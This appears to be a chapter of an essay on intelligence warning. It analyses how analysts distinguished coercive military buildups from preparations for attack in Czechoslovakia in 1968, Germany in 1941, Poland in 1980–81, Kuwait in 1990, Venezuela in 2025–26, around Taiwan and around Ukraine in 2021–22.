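Cameras are much less useful for many of the preparations that matter most. A photograph may show a field hospital but not whether there is blood in its refrigerators, and it can't show how many of a division's reservists have reported for duty. Some of the events Grabo lists as her most specific indicators, such as a transfer of command or the assignment of interrogators, may take place mostly on paper. An observer of Able Archer could have photographed an aircraft taxiing with a warhead under its wing without being able to tell that the warhead was a dummy. Governments also know that private observers are watching, so they can hide some preparations and leave others in the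 open for a rival to see.

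## Czechoslovakia in 1968

American analysts had been reporting the buildup for weeks when the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968, but many were still surprised. Some had thought the troops were there to frighten the Czechoslovak government, and others had thought the danger had passed. Grabo, who worked on warning intelligence at the time, believed the preparations had pointed to an invasion.

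### The reforms and the Soviet reaction

Alexander Dubček became leader of Czechoslovakia's Communist Party in January 1968. He allowed more freedom of speech, gave the national assembly powers that the party had held, and moved towards real elections. Donald Steury, a CIA historian, writes that Dubček also took care to assure Soviet leaders that his country would stay in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Dubček and his allies feared a repeat of 1956, when Soviet troops crushed the revolt in Hungary.

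Soviet leaders had strong reasons to stop him. In a war with NATO, the Czechoslovak army would have been in the first wave of the attack on southern Germany. Soviet leaders also feared that the reforms would spread to neighbouring countries. In an essay in the CIA booklet *Lessons Learned from the 1968 Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia*, the historian Mark Kramer adds that the Warsaw Pact was already weakening. Albania had sided with China, and Romania no longer allowed joint manoeuvres on its territory.

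Soviet leaders also had reasons to hold back. Kramer argues that better relations with the United States had given them hopes of arms control and trade, which an invasion would endanger. On 20 May the Soviet government told the Johnson administration that it was again interested in arms talks. In April CIA analysts had concluded that Soviet leaders had "grudgingly accepted" the reforms, as long as the Communist Party stayed in control and Czechoslovakia kept its military and economic commitments. The analysts also noted that the Soviet Union had not cut off deliveries of fuel, flour and iron ore, though doing so would have been an easier way to apply pressure.

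### The buildup from May to July

Soviet troops in Poland and East Germany moved towards the Czechoslovak border between 8 and 10 May, a few days after Dubček had met Soviet leaders in Moscow. American intelligence noticed almost at once. On 9 May the CIA counted 39 Soviet divisions that could take part in an intervention, but its analysts thought Moscow was "saber-rattling" to slow the reforms.

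The first Warsaw Pact troops entered Czechoslovakia on 31 May for an exercise called Šumava, which ran from 20 to 30 June and mainly practised command and communications. Many of the Soviet troops stayed after it ended. On 12 July CIA analysts described their presence as a sign that Moscow was ready to intervene by force in the worst case. The analysts also passed on a report that the Soviet commander of the Warsaw Pact had proposed another exercise in Czechoslovakia for August.

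The same day, the CIA's Board of National Estimates considered what might satisfy the Soviet leaders. Its chairman was now Abbot Smith, the historian who had written about capabilities in 1956. Dubček could impose press censorship, arrest the people who wrote a reformist manifesto, dismiss some of his liberal colleagues or let foreign troops stay permanently, but the board thought any of these would be very hard for him. Five days later it told Richard Helms, the CIA's director, that it could not predict what event might trigger an invasion, but that suitable concessions would make one unnecessary.

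In the middle of July, the Soviet army began calling up reservists and civilian vehicles in the western Soviet Union. On 23 July the Soviet government announced a large exercise for its rear services, the units that supply, transport and repair an army. The exercise, called Niemen, spread to Poland and East Germany a week later. By 26 July the CIA had learned that the Polish government was under great pressure to prepare for an invasion, and that five Polish divisions were at a high state of readiness. Soviet troops from the Baltic and Belorussian military districts began entering Poland around 28 July. By the end of the month four Soviet divisions in Hungary were reportedly moving into the field. Most of the Soviet troops left over from the June exercise had withdrawn from Czechoslovakia but stayed just outside it, and their route signs still stood on the roads leading into the country.

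On 2 August the CIA's Office of Strategic Research drew these reports together. Its analysts wrote that five field armies were in position near the border and that Soviet tactical air forces in the area had grown by 70 per cent. They concluded that the Soviet high command had taken about two weeks to complete enough preparations to intervene "if that is deemed necessary by the political leadership".

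### How many divisions were in Poland

The first news of the troop movements into Poland came largely from tourists. Within two or three days of the first crossings, half a dozen had volunteered reports of heavy movements at several places along the Soviet border. Western observers soon located two assembly areas, north and south of Warsaw, but could not enter either.

Grabo and other warning analysts were ready to report that substantial forces were arriving. Order-of-battle analysts again wanted firmer evidence, which delayed recognition of part of the buildup. The disagreement was milder than in 1950 or 1956. According to Grabo, Poland eventually held 11 or 12 Soviet divisions instead of the usual two. She admitted that even the warning analysts would hardly have believed that figure in early August.

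The declassified record only partly supports Grabo's account. The CIA memorandum of 2 August confirms when the troops began to arrive but gives no number of divisions in Poland. The CIA did not know the full scale of the mobilisation, although it thought the mobilisation could support twice as many Soviet ground troops as were normally in Eastern Europe. Steury, the CIA historian, writes that 20 Warsaw Pact divisions invaded with about 250,000 men and that ten Soviet divisions moved into the positions they had left. Grabo also described the extra divisions in Poland as a backup force, and subtracting the usual two from her figure leaves nine or ten. The totals fit, but Steury does not say that all ten divisions came from Poland, so his figure does not independently confirm hers.

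His statement that nearly 40 Soviet divisions were on the move in August is harder to accept. That number is close to the CIA's May count of all available Soviet divisions, and his own figures for the invasion and backup forces add up to only 30, including allied troops.

### Why the supply units mattered

On 2 August, CIA analysts explained how the July buildup differed from the earlier movements. A Soviet division could travel far on its own but could fight for only a few days without outside support. That support came from a front, a wartime command above an army, with its own supply and transport units. Except in East Germany, the Soviet army had few such units in peacetime and had to form them from reservists and civilian trucks. The divisions that approached Czechoslovakia in May and June lacked this support, so the analysts judged that they were mainly a show of force. The July call-up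 began to provide the missing support, on a scale the analysts had never seen in peacetime.

Grabo thought the supply effort was perhaps the most decisive evidence. The Soviet army took trucks and drivers at the height of the harvest, when farms most needed them, used them to carry supplies from the Soviet Union to forward bases, and kept them until the autumn. She conceded that someone could, with difficulty, have explained the combat divisions as mere pressure on Czechoslovakia, but she wrote that there was "no conceivable need" for the supply buildup except an actual invasion.

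The supply effort was strong evidence against an empty bluff, which hardly needed thousands of reservists in the middle of the harvest. But it could not show whether Soviet leaders had finally decided to invade or were still waiting for Dubček's answer. A government that would invade only if he refused its demands would need the same trucks as one that had already decided, because it would want to be able to act soon after he refused. It might also want the trucks to make its threat credible, since Dubček's own generals belonged to the alliance and knew how Soviet forces were organised.

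The contrast between May and July may also have been less sharp than the CIA thought. Grabo reported that American intelligence had missed a call-up of Soviet reservists in May to fill out the units sent to the border. Those units may still have lacked supply troops, but some were closer to wartime strength than analysts realised. The analysts read the May movements as sabre-rattling partly because they had missed the call-up.

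### The announced exercises

The Soviet government called much of this activity an exercise. Niemen ended on 10 August, and an air defence exercise called Skyshield ran from the next day until the invasion. Grabo considered the label a token deception, because the supply movements were unlike anything the Soviet army normally did in Eastern Europe.

The label was still persuasive for a time. *Intelligence, warning, and policy*, historian Melanie Brand's study of how the Johnson administration handled the crisis, quotes a note that Art McCafferty sent on 25 July to Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser. McCafferty wrote that he and "the intelligence people" thought an exercise was more likely than preparations for combat.

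Grabo wrote that American intelligence recognised the July call-up largely because the Soviet government had announced it. This gives some support to the view that the forces were there to put pressure on Dubček, because a government trying to frighten him would want him to know about the reservists and would have reason to hide them only if it planned a surprise attack. The publicity is still only weak evidence of a bluff, since the Soviet army could not easily have hidden the loss of so many trucks, and announcing an exercise at least offered an innocent explanation.

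### The lull in early August

Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders met at Čierna, on their common border, from 29 July to 1 August. On 3 August they joined other Warsaw Pact leaders in Bratislava and signed a statement of solidarity. The Soviet press stopped attacking Czechoslovakia, the last Soviet troops from the June exercise left the country, and most members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, went on holiday near the Black Sea. On 9 August the CIA's weekly summary carried an article titled "Czechoslovakia Wins Respite From the USSR", which is listed in Brand's notes.

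Grabo argued that the military evidence gave no reason to relax. American analysts had judged the Soviet forces highly ready to invade around 1 August because most of the combat divisions were in place. When nothing happened in the next few days, the analysts put less emphasis on the danger. But the forces' ability to invade was still growing. Supplies were still arriving, the Niemen exercise had more than a week to run, and troops continued to enter northern Poland well into the month. Senior commanders then inspected the forward units. Grabo thought the forces had probably not been fully ready on 1 August, so the quiet days that followed were weak evidence of whether they would attack.

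She is persuasive about the forces but gives too little weight to the politics. An agreement, a truce in the press and a holiday for the leadership were all more likely if Soviet leaders had postponed an invasion, and they probably had postponed it. Analysts therefore had some reason to think an attack in the following week was less likely than it had been at the end of July.

Analysts should also have looked for signs that the Soviet army was standing down. If Soviet leaders had thought the agreement settled the matter, they would have had good reason to send reservists and trucks back to the harvest, but they kept the forces in place. Analysts could have named demobilisation as the sign that would reassure them, and reported each week that they had not seen it.

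An American reconnaissance satellite was in orbit during these weeks, but it returned its film in a capsule, which the United States recovered only after the invasion. The pictures showed airfields packed with aircraft, and Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones. Steury thinks the satellite was unnecessary because other sources had already shown that the Warsaw Pact was mobilised for an invasion. But despite this evidence, the CIA did not know whether the Soviet Union would invade. The crosses could have helped answer that question, because they would be much more useful in an invasion than in a bluff.

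### The warning to President Johnson

According to Steury's CIA essay, American signals intelligence detected a Soviet military communications blackout across Central Europe on 18 August. On the morning of 20 August, Helms discussed the crisis with two senior officials. One of them had a news agency report that Soviet leaders had been called back to Moscow for an urgent Politburo meeting. Soviet leaders normally spent August at their country houses, and Soviet forces in Central Europe were on alert. The three men concluded that something was about to happen, most probably an invasion.

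Helms took this conclusion to Johnson the same day. The president rejected it, saying, "Dick, that Moscow meeting is to talk about us." Johnson knew, but Helms did not, that the two governments were due to announce on 21 August that they would hold talks on limiting nuclear arms. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had proposed in a letter received on 19 August that the talks begin in Leningrad on 30 September.

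Johnson's explanation of the meeting was reasonable, because a summons to Moscow was much less alarming to someone who had seen the letter. But the letter did not account for the large number of troops still mobilised around Czechoslovakia after the agreement at Bratislava. Helms knew about the troops but not the letter, so he could not answer Johnson's objection when Johnson raised it.

Soviet special forces landed at Prague airport at 11 p.m. local time that night. Even if Johnson had agreed with Helms, he would have had only hours to act. Rostow later recalled that the Soviet ambassador's call to the White House that afternoon had been a warning, because Johnson knew at once that it must mean an invasion. Brand found no evidence for this account in the documents released so far.

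### When Soviet leaders decided

Soviet leaders carried out the final military planning on 19 July, according to Mikhail Prozumenshchikov's study of the Politburo's decisions, which Brand cites. They decided to use the plan about four weeks later. Grabo placed the final decisions at leadership meetings on 16 and 17 August, and Steury gives 18 August. The chronology in *Lessons Learned* lists an emergency Politburo meeting on 19 August. All these dates fall after the Bratislava agreement and after most of the invasion force was in place.

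On 21 August CIA analysts, who had no access to the Politburo, had already argued that the decision to invade must have come late. The Soviet leaders had broken off their holidays, given only a flimsy public justification for the invasion, and failed to produce a new Czechoslovak leadership quickly. These signs were not conclusive, because an army can have a plan ready for weeks while its government handles the politics badly. In another memorandum that day, CIA analysts suggested that Soviet leaders had called a wider party meeting to approve a decision they had already made. That decision could still have been recent.

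The analysts then tried to explain what had changed since Čierna. Dubček had shown few signs of bringing his country back into line. The leaders of Yugoslavia and Romania, two communist states that resisted Soviet control, had visited Prague. A Czechoslovak party congress was due to open on 9 September and would probably have confirmed the reforms, removing the last hope of stopping them from within. The analysts also suspected that the cost of keeping the forces mobilised had put pressure on Soviet leaders either to use them or to send them home. If so, the buildup was evidence of an intention and also helped bring about the final decision.

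Whether Moscow intended to invade in May or July therefore depends on what "intended" means. In May Soviet leaders wanted to halt the reforms and were using troops to press for that goal, but this does not show that they had a plan to invade. By 19 July, or soon afterwards, they intended to invade if Dubček did not restore control by other means, and they had a military plan and a mobilisation to support that intention. In mid-August they decided that he would not restore control.

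This is a more qualified success for Grabo than her account suggests. She taught that actions result from decisions, and disliked reports which noted that an enemy could attack "if he should decide to do so". She thought this wording implied that the enemy was moving troops without a plan. The CIA's warning of 2 August ended in nearly those words, and it was literally correct, because Soviet leaders had not yet decided to invade. But they had decided to prepare an invasion and commit heavy resources to it, and the wording barely conveyed that decision's importance.

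Grabo also suggested that the military evidence alone could support the theory that commanders had always scheduled the attack for 20 August. A few days before that date, however, the Politburo was still deciding whether to attack, which is hard to reconcile with the theory unless the date was only provisional.

One correct inference about Czechoslovakia also can't establish how often buildups lead to war. If Dubček had brought back censorship and dismissed his liberal colleagues at the end of July, the Soviet Union might have sent its reservists home. Historians might then describe the same trucks and divisions in Poland as a successful threat.

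### Grabo's five questions

Grabo proposed five questions for judging whether a government will use force: whether its leaders are committed to an objective, whether force could achieve it, whether they have enough force, whether their other options have run out, and whether the risk is tolerable. An attack is likely if the answer to all five is a firm yes, and less likely if any answer is no. For the Soviet Union in 1968, Grabo answered yes to all five.

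Most of her answers would also have been reasonable at the time. The crisis had preoccupied Soviet leaders all summer, their army could plainly occupy the country, and no Western government was likely to fight for it. The risk was mainly political, since an invasion could damage relations with the United States and further divide the communist world.

It was much harder to judge whether the political options had run out. Grabo acknowledged that some people would disagree, but she thought they had, because she saw little reason to expect more pressure to work. An analyst writing on 5 August, however, had just seen the two sides reach an agreement, and the Soviet Union had not tried a full economic embargo. He could reasonably have concluded that options remained. Grabo's rule would then have led him to think an invasion less likely, as many analysts did.

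Grabo's answer to this was that the number of measures Soviet leaders tried before invading showed how serious they were about their objective. That is a good reason to believe they would not accept the reforms, but a weaker reason to expect an invasion, because leaders who badly wanted to avoid one would also try everything else first. The five questions would still have been useful in early August, because they would have directed analysts' attention to the point in doubt, which was whether Soviet leaders thought the Čierna agreement was working.

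### Was it an intelligence failure?

The day after the invasion, Helms told colleagues that intelligence had basically done its job, citing the memorandum of 2 August. Steury agrees in his CIA essay, writing that accurate warning had been "pouring in all summer", that nobody had seen the Soviet forces stand down, and that the agencies never withdrew their warning. He finds it hard to see how Johnson could have had more notice.

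A draft review from November 1968, printed in the CIA booklet, gives a similar account with more reservations. It concludes that reports correctly distinguished the small deployments in May, the June exercise and the large mobilisation that followed, and made clear that the Soviet Union could invade. But the agencies could not report when Soviet leaders decided to invade, when the troops received their orders or when they began to move. The review recommends that an objective interagency group study the evidence further.

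Brand is much more critical. She argues that the agencies misread Soviet priorities and failed to convey the growing chance of military action. She thinks their warnings were not forceful enough to overcome the belief that Soviet leaders would hold back, or convincing enough to change American policy.

Steury's account supports much of Grabo's criticism. He reports that most American analysts continued to expect restraint even after the CIA had warned that the exercises might be signs of an intervention. In Grabo's sense of the word, policymakers have not received a warning when analysts tell them that a country can invade but think it probably won't. Grabo thought the collectors had performed outstandingly and blamed the analysts, who put off a judgment, apparently hoping for more specific evidence. A capability report was valuable, but Johnson still had to decide for himself how likely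 an invasion was.

The lack of any policy change is weaker evidence of failure. The United States was not going to fight the Soviet Union over Czechoslovakia, so even an excellent warning might have changed little, though it could have led Johnson to prepare a diplomatic response or delay the announcement of the arms talks. His reply to Helms is better evidence for Brand, because it shows that after a summer of reports he still did not take the military evidence seriously on the day of the invasion.

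*Mind Games* (2019), another article by Brand, examines the role of cognitive bias in American analysts' judgments of the early months of the crisis. Bias is a plausible part of the explanation for their wrong forecast, but the error alone does not prove it. Soviet leaders had good reasons for restraint and hesitated until August, so analysts could reason soundly and still expect them to hold back.

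It would be stronger evidence of bias if analysts had treated reassuring evidence differently from alarming evidence. In early August, the agreement at Bratislava quickly reduced their concern, while the divisions arriving in Poland did little to increase it. But the order-of-battle rules delayed recognition of those divisions, which may explain part of the difference. Even unbiased analysts could have underestimated the danger if they relied on the official count.

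## Buildups meant to coerce and buildups meant for attack

Some American analysts took the Soviet forces around Czechoslovakia in 1968 for a *coercive buildup*, a military buildup meant to win concessions by threat. Such a buildup is hard to tell from preparation for war because a threat works only if the target believes it. If Arda wants Belmar to hand over the province without a fight, Belmar has to believe that a refusal will bring an invasion. Belmar's analysts know what an invasion requires, so Arda may have to move divisions, pontoons and fuel to the river, just as it would if it meant to cross.

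### What an expensive threat shows

A *costly signal* is an action expensive or risky enough that an actor without the intention it signals would be less likely to take it. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they spend money in advance, for instance by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they make backing down later more damaging to themselves, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning.

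Suppose Arda's ministers demand a province from Belmar. The province is worth 30 to them, a war to take it would cost them 50, and they are sure they would win. Fighting would leave them 20 worse off, so they would rather back down if Belmar refuses. Mobilising the army costs 10, but that money is gone whether they fight or not, so it does not change their preference. They may still mobilise, because the threat is worth making if they think the chance that Belmar will give in is better than one in three. Belmar can infer from the mobilisation that they value the province at more than 10, but not that they would fight for it.

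Now suppose the ministers also promise the public that they will recover the province, and would lose 25 in political standing if they backed down. They would lose 20 by going to war, so war is now the better choice. The promise has changed what they would do, although they lost nothing by making it.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. A signal rules out bluffing only if it is so expensive that leaders unwilling to fight would not send it. In this example, if Belmar were certain to give in, mobilisation would have to cost at least 30 to rule out bluffing. Real analysts seldom know how much a province is worth to a rival's ministers, so they can't tell whether a mobilisation was expensive enough.

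Slantchev, another political scientist, objects that military moves both sink costs and tie hands. Sending troops to the river costs money, but it also makes an invasion easier. If their presence cuts the cost of the war from 50 to 25, Arda's ministers would gain 5 by fighting and would no longer want to back down. Belmar's analysts should therefore ask how much a preparation would help an attack and how much it cost. A naval parade might cost as much as the pontoons without making a crossing any more likely.

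Grabo thought that states do not ordinarily pay for a large buildup without expecting to use it. But a government trying to coerce its neighbour does expect to use its forces, at least as a threat. It may also intend to attack if the threat fails, as Grabo believed the United States did over Cuba in 1962, which is neither a bluff nor a settled decision to invade.

### Germany and the Soviet Union in 1941

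By June 1941 Germany had about three million soldiers near the Soviet border. Soviet intelligence had followed much of the buildup, which had begun the previous summer. Germany spread harmless cover stories, such as that the troops were training out of reach of British bombers for an invasion of England. Many diplomats and officials, in Moscow and elsewhere, instead expected Hitler to demand grain, oil or territory, and to attack only if Stalin refused. Barton Whaley, a deception researcher, later argued that Germany had encouraged this expectation so that the Soviet Union would wait for an ultimatum.

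Richard Sorge, a German journalist in Tokyo who spied for Soviet military intelligence, had good sources in the German embassy there. In May 1941 he reported that war with Germany might begin at the end of the month, but also that the danger might pass for that year. Around 1 June he reported that the ambassador expected an attack in the second half of June. This was correct, but his superiors distrusted the message and filed it with suspected provocations. They had some grounds for doubt, since Sorge was only relaying what Berlin had told the ambassador, and his earlier report had allowed for peace.

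On 14 June the Soviet press published an official statement that Germany had made no demands. If Hitler had wanted concessions, this would have been a good opportunity to name them. The German government did not respond, and on 22 June its army attacked without an ultimatum.

The ultimatum theory was dangerous because more troops could not disprove it. Each new division made both an attack easier and a threat more impressive, so someone who held the theory could watch the buildup grow without changing his mind. He also expected a demand before any attack, which would give him one more warning.

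### Poland in 1980 and 1981

Solidarity, an independent trade union, grew out of the Polish strikes of summer 1980 and soon challenged the Communist Party's control of the country. American analysts believed that Soviet leaders wanted the Polish government to suppress Solidarity, but they doubted that Polish soldiers would fire on Poles. They therefore expected the Soviet Union to send in its own troops, probably 30 or more divisions.

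The history of the crisis published by the CIA (2000) shows how little the agency could see. In November bad weather hid most Soviet bases, and the agency knew the condition of only 12 of the 39 divisions in the western Soviet Union. It had seen activity in six of them, some of which may have been routine training. It had seen very little at the support depots, which had provided the strongest indicator in 1968.

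At the end of the month the Soviet command in East Germany closed almost all of the area bordering Poland to Western military observers until 9 December. On 2 December the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, told President Carter in a note that he believed Soviet forces were getting ready to intervene, but did not know whether their leaders had decided to. According to the attached memorandum, a few divisions were mobilising, so others probably were too, unseen. The next day Carter publicly described an "unprecedented buildup".

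Direct evidence arrived on 5 December in a report from Ryszard Kuklinski, a colonel on the Polish General Staff who had been helping the CIA since the early 1970s. He said that a Polish general had accepted a plan to admit 15 Soviet, two Czechoslovak and one East German divisions under the pretext of manoeuvres. They were to be ready to cross the border on 8 December, a date consistent with the border closure. But the divisions did not cross. Warsaw Pact leaders had met in Moscow on the day the report arrived, and CIA analysts concluded from the communiqué that the leaders had given the Polish government more time.

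Kuklinski had reported a plan and a date of readiness, but not an order. Kramer (2009) writes in *The Kuklinski Files and the Polish Crisis of 1980-1981* that East European archives confirm the planning, and that the troops were meant to support the imposition of martial law. The documents therefore suggest a third possibility besides bluff and invasion, in which foreign troops would have backed a crackdown by the Polish government.

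Soviet pressure continued for another year. Marshal Kulikov, who commanded the Warsaw Pact's forces, and his deputy repeatedly visited Warsaw, and Kramer describes their trips as partly coercive diplomacy. Meanwhile, the Polish authorities completed their own plans for martial law. The CIA's *Preparing for Martial Law* attributes this work partly to Soviet pressure and partly to the authorities' concern for self-preservation.

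On 12 December 1981 the Polish army and police suppressed Solidarity. Washington was surprised, although Kuklinski had sent it detailed plans for the crackdown before he fled Poland in November. In *US Intelligence and the Polish Crisis 1980-1981*, MacEachin (2001), who had worked on the crisis as an analyst, blames a fixed belief among analysts and policymakers that the Polish army would not act against its own people without a Soviet invasion. Nelson's memoir, *US Strategic Early Warning in Poland (1980-1981)*, claims that US Army intelligence in Europe had foreseen martial law more than a year ahead. If so, Washington did not adopt its view.

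MacEachin also found that the Soviet Union was not preparing even a small supporting force when martial law began. This is good evidence that it did not intend to invade then. It is much weaker evidence about Soviet intentions in December 1980, when Soviet leaders may have been bluffing, may have meant to intervene if the Polish government lost control, or may have drawn back partly because of Carter's warnings.

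### Kuwait in 1990

On 17 July 1990 Saddam Hussein threatened Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates for producing more oil than their quotas allowed. Iraq also wanted its war debts cancelled, and accused Kuwait of taking Iraqi land and oil. A week later, according to a US Department of Defense chronology (1996), the Pentagon estimated that almost 100,000 Iraqi troops were on the border.

Analysts in the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) disagreed about whether Iraq's deployment was meant to pressure Kuwait or to invade it. According to the agency's own record of the crisis, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, its senior officer for the Middle East told the director on 19 July that the activity was "not a rehearsal". The next day, an article in the agency's digest said Iraq was unlikely to use significant force. An assessment on 25 July said Iraq could occupy all of Kuwait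 within five days, but interpreted the deployment as pressure. On 27 July, the digest reported that tensions were subsiding, while the Middle East officer and several analysts told Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq was going to invade.

Charles Allen, the national intelligence officer for warning, had reached the same conclusion about a week before the attack. In *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel 1997), he says the force was "much more than was necessary for a limited seizure" of Kuwait's part of a shared oilfield. Allen relied mainly on images of the troops, and Saddam's speeches were not central to his analysis. Mitzel thinks the speeches should have made an invasion look nearly certain by 17 July. This claim is too strong, because a ruler who only wanted money might have made the same threats. Allen's argument is better, although he gave it to Mitzel six years after the attack.

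Pat Lang of the DIA argued on 30 July that if Saddam was bluffing, he had moved "a force disproportionate to the task at hand." Bob Woodward's *The Commanders* (1991) recounts that General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this was only Lang's personal assessment. Iraq did not yet have enough communications or munitions in place, or any aircraft to support a ground attack. Powell was asking for reasonable evidence. But by 1 August, analysts had confirmed that the artillery needed for an offensive had moved forward, and the DIA warned that an invasion was imminent. Iraq attacked early the next day.

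President Bush had also heard from Arab leaders who knew Saddam and thought he would not invade. Bruce Riedel, a CIA official at the time, recalled in the Brookings Institution's *The Kuwait Crisis 25 Years Later* (2015) that Bush gave their view more weight than his intelligence agencies' warnings. The United States had no agents in Iraq who could have resolved the disagreement. Bush's choice fits a pattern that Yarhi-Milo describes in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how governments judge long-term intentions. She argues that leaders often prefer vivid personal impressions to costly signals, while intelligence agencies concentrate on military evidence.

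### Telling the two apart

These cases suggest several tests, but they can't show how well any of them works, because it is easy to find a test that fits three known outcomes.

One test is whether a rival hides preparations that would help an attack. A preparation puts pressure on the target only if the target learns of it, so a bluffer has little reason to make one in secret. In November 1980, by contrast, Polish television showed films of Soviet and Polish troops on joint exercises, supposedly held in the previous few days. The trees had leaves and the soldiers wore summer uniforms, though Poland was cold and snowy. The broadcast was meant to frighten people and was not evidence of new preparations for an invasion.

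But Kuklinski reported that in 1981 Soviet officers secretly set up military communications equipment at some 20 sites in Poland. According to Kramer, they did this without the Polish government's knowledge, and no invasion followed. A government that intended to attack only under certain conditions would also have reason to prepare in secret, so hidden preparations are better evidence against a bluff than for a decision to invade. As in 1968, openness is only weak evidence of a bluff, because an attacker may be unable to hide its forces. Riedel pointed out that armoured divisions are easy to find in a desert.

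Supplies beyond what a threat needs are probably a better sign of a planned attack, as Grabo stressed in the case of Czechoslovakia. This test worked well in Poland. On 4 December 1980, American intelligence had evidence on 11 of the 25 divisions most likely to invade, and only two were mobilising. It had also seen none of the large supply effort that an invasion by 30 divisions would require. Reports of a possible invasion went beyond this evidence, although poor weather also kept analysts from getting firm evidence against one.

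Iraq's buildup near Kuwait in 1990 was harder to interpret. On 21 July Iraq's armoured units had no supply units with them. By 23 July Iraq was setting up a supply site near the border, and on 27 July the DIA received reports that the Republican Guard's supply columns were moving south. Three days later, Powell still considered the munitions inadequate. A short attack on a small, weak neighbour requires far fewer supplies than an invasion of Poland, so analysts have to compare the supplies in place with what the particular operation they fear would need.

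The size of the force is less useful for detecting a bluff than Lang suggested. A ruler who wants to frighten his neighbour may send more troops than he needs. Allen's comparison was sounder because it separated two uses of force. If Saddam had wanted only the oilfield, he could have taken it with fewer troops.

Urgency did little to distinguish buildups meant for attack from those meant to coerce. Iraq massed its army in about two weeks before attacking, while Germany built up its forces over many months. The Warsaw Pact forces that were supposed to be ready by 8 December 1980 also had a close deadline, but they did not invade. A government that has set a deadline for concessions will also hurry.

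Analysts can learn more by asking what the rival wants and whether the target could give it. A government that is trying to coerce another has to say what would satisfy it, at least in private. Germany made no demands in June 1941, even after Moscow had invited them, and this should have counted heavily against the theory that an ultimatum was coming. In Poland the Soviet demand was clear, and Polish leaders could meet it by suppressing Solidarity themselves. They delayed for more than a year, but the demand gave Soviet leaders a way to get what they wanted without invading.

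Iraq's neighbours met some of its demands. Kuwait and the Emirates agreed to produce less oil, and on 27 July the oil-exporting countries raised their price to $21 a barrel. Iraqi newspapers went on treating Kuwait's actions as new insults. Analysts could have noticed that concessions were not reducing the threat, although Iraq had not received everything it asked for. In an assessment of 30 July, the DIA still expected military action only "if Kuwait is resolute". Chardell (2023) suggests that money might not have been enough because Iraq's leaders had come to believe that Kuwait's royal family was part of an American plot against them.

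Analysts can also consider what the rival would lose by standing down. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's list, including the instalment cost, which a government incurs over time. In his experiments, each kind of signal improved credibility when the costs were high. Keeping an army in the field plausibly carries an instalment cost, and CIA analysts suspected that this expense helped push Soviet leaders to a decision in 1968.

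Germany would have wasted much of the 1941 campaigning season by keeping three million men idle. The Soviet Union had mobilised few divisions around Poland, so it could easily give the Polish leaders more time. Saddam's public accusations probably made it harder for him to withdraw without a large concession. But leaders can declare victory or call the buildup an exercise, and Russia withdrew some of the forces it had massed near Ukraine in spring 2021. A leader who would lose a lot by standing down is less likely to wait long, but analysts still have to judge how the buildup will end.

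### The US force near Venezuela, 2025–26

In August 2025 the United States began assembling warships, aircraft and marines in the Caribbean. It said they were there to stop drug trafficking, and in September it began destroying boats that it accused of carrying drugs. An aircraft carrier joined the force in November. Some observers thought the force was meant to frighten President Nicolás Maduro into leaving office or persuade his generals to remove him. Others expected strikes on Venezuela itself. Those who doubted that the United States would invade pointed out that the force had far too few ground troops to occupy the country.

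The sceptics were right about occupation, but on 3 January 2026 American forces struck targets in and around Caracas and captured Maduro in a raid. The force was large enough for that, and the buildup may have been meant to coerce for months before it became preparation for the raid. Anyone who asked only whether the United States could invade would have missed the possibility of a raid. The American terms were a better sign of danger, because a ruler is much less likely to give up his office than to change his oil policy.

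### Chinese exercises around Taiwan

China held large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited the island, and it held more in each of the next three years. The exercises are partly coercive, since China uses them to punish Taiwanese and American actions it dislikes, but they also let its forces practise operations such as a blockade.

Chinese military aircraft rarely crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait before 2022 but have crossed it routinely since, so a crossing is now weak evidence that an attack is coming. Soviet warships in the Mediterranean likewise became a weaker sign of attack once the Soviet Union began to keep a naval squadron there. Taiwan's analysts can still look for steps that the exercises leave out, such as a mass call-up of reservists or large stocks of blood near the ports. Those steps would be most useful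 as warning of an invasion. A blockade would need fewer of them, and Chinese ships already in position for an exercise could begin one with much less notice.

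## Russia's buildup around Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

Russia massed troops around Ukraine twice in a year. After the first buildup, in spring 2021, it sent most of the soldiers back to their bases. The second began that autumn and ended in the invasion of 24 February 2022. Until the last few weeks before the invasion, the two buildups were hard to tell apart by troop numbers alone.

### The two deployments

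On 31 March 2021 the US military command in Europe raised its alert to "potential imminent crisis". *Unpacking the Russian Troop Buildup along Ukraine's Border*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes the change to estimates of more than 100,000 Russian troops near Ukraine's border and in Crimea. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that Ukrainian sources suggested as many as 80,000. EU officials cut an earlier, higher figure to just over 100,000.

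Russia did little to hide these troops. *Russia's Coercive Diplomacy* (Lee, 2021) describes scores of videos of tanks and artillery on TikTok and other sites. Moscow called the activity a routine readiness check, although it went well beyond the exercises Russia had reported. On 22 April, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu ordered the troops home but told them to leave their weapons in western Russia for another exercise later that year (Isachenkov, 2021, *Russia orders troop pullback, but keeps weapons near Ukraine*). Soldiers of the 41st Army returned to their distant bases by train and left their equipment at the Pogonovo training ground near Voronezh.

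An army that really meant to hold an exercise in September might also leave its tanks in place, to avoid hauling them across Russia twice. But soldiers travel faster than tanks, so the stored equipment would shorten the warning of any later attack, whatever Russia intended in April. The Intercept (2022) reports that American intelligence recognised this.

In late October the 41st Army began loading the equipment onto trains, according to Janes (2021), a defence publisher. This was consistent with Shoigu's promise to send it home after the exercise. But satellite images in CSIS's *Moscow’s Continuing Ukrainian Buildup* then showed parts of the same army at Yelnya, still in western Russia, and this time Russia had announced no exercise to explain the movements. Janes' *Russia builds up forces on Ukrainian border* advised treating the autumn buildup as a continuation of the spring one, because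 many of the units had never left the area.

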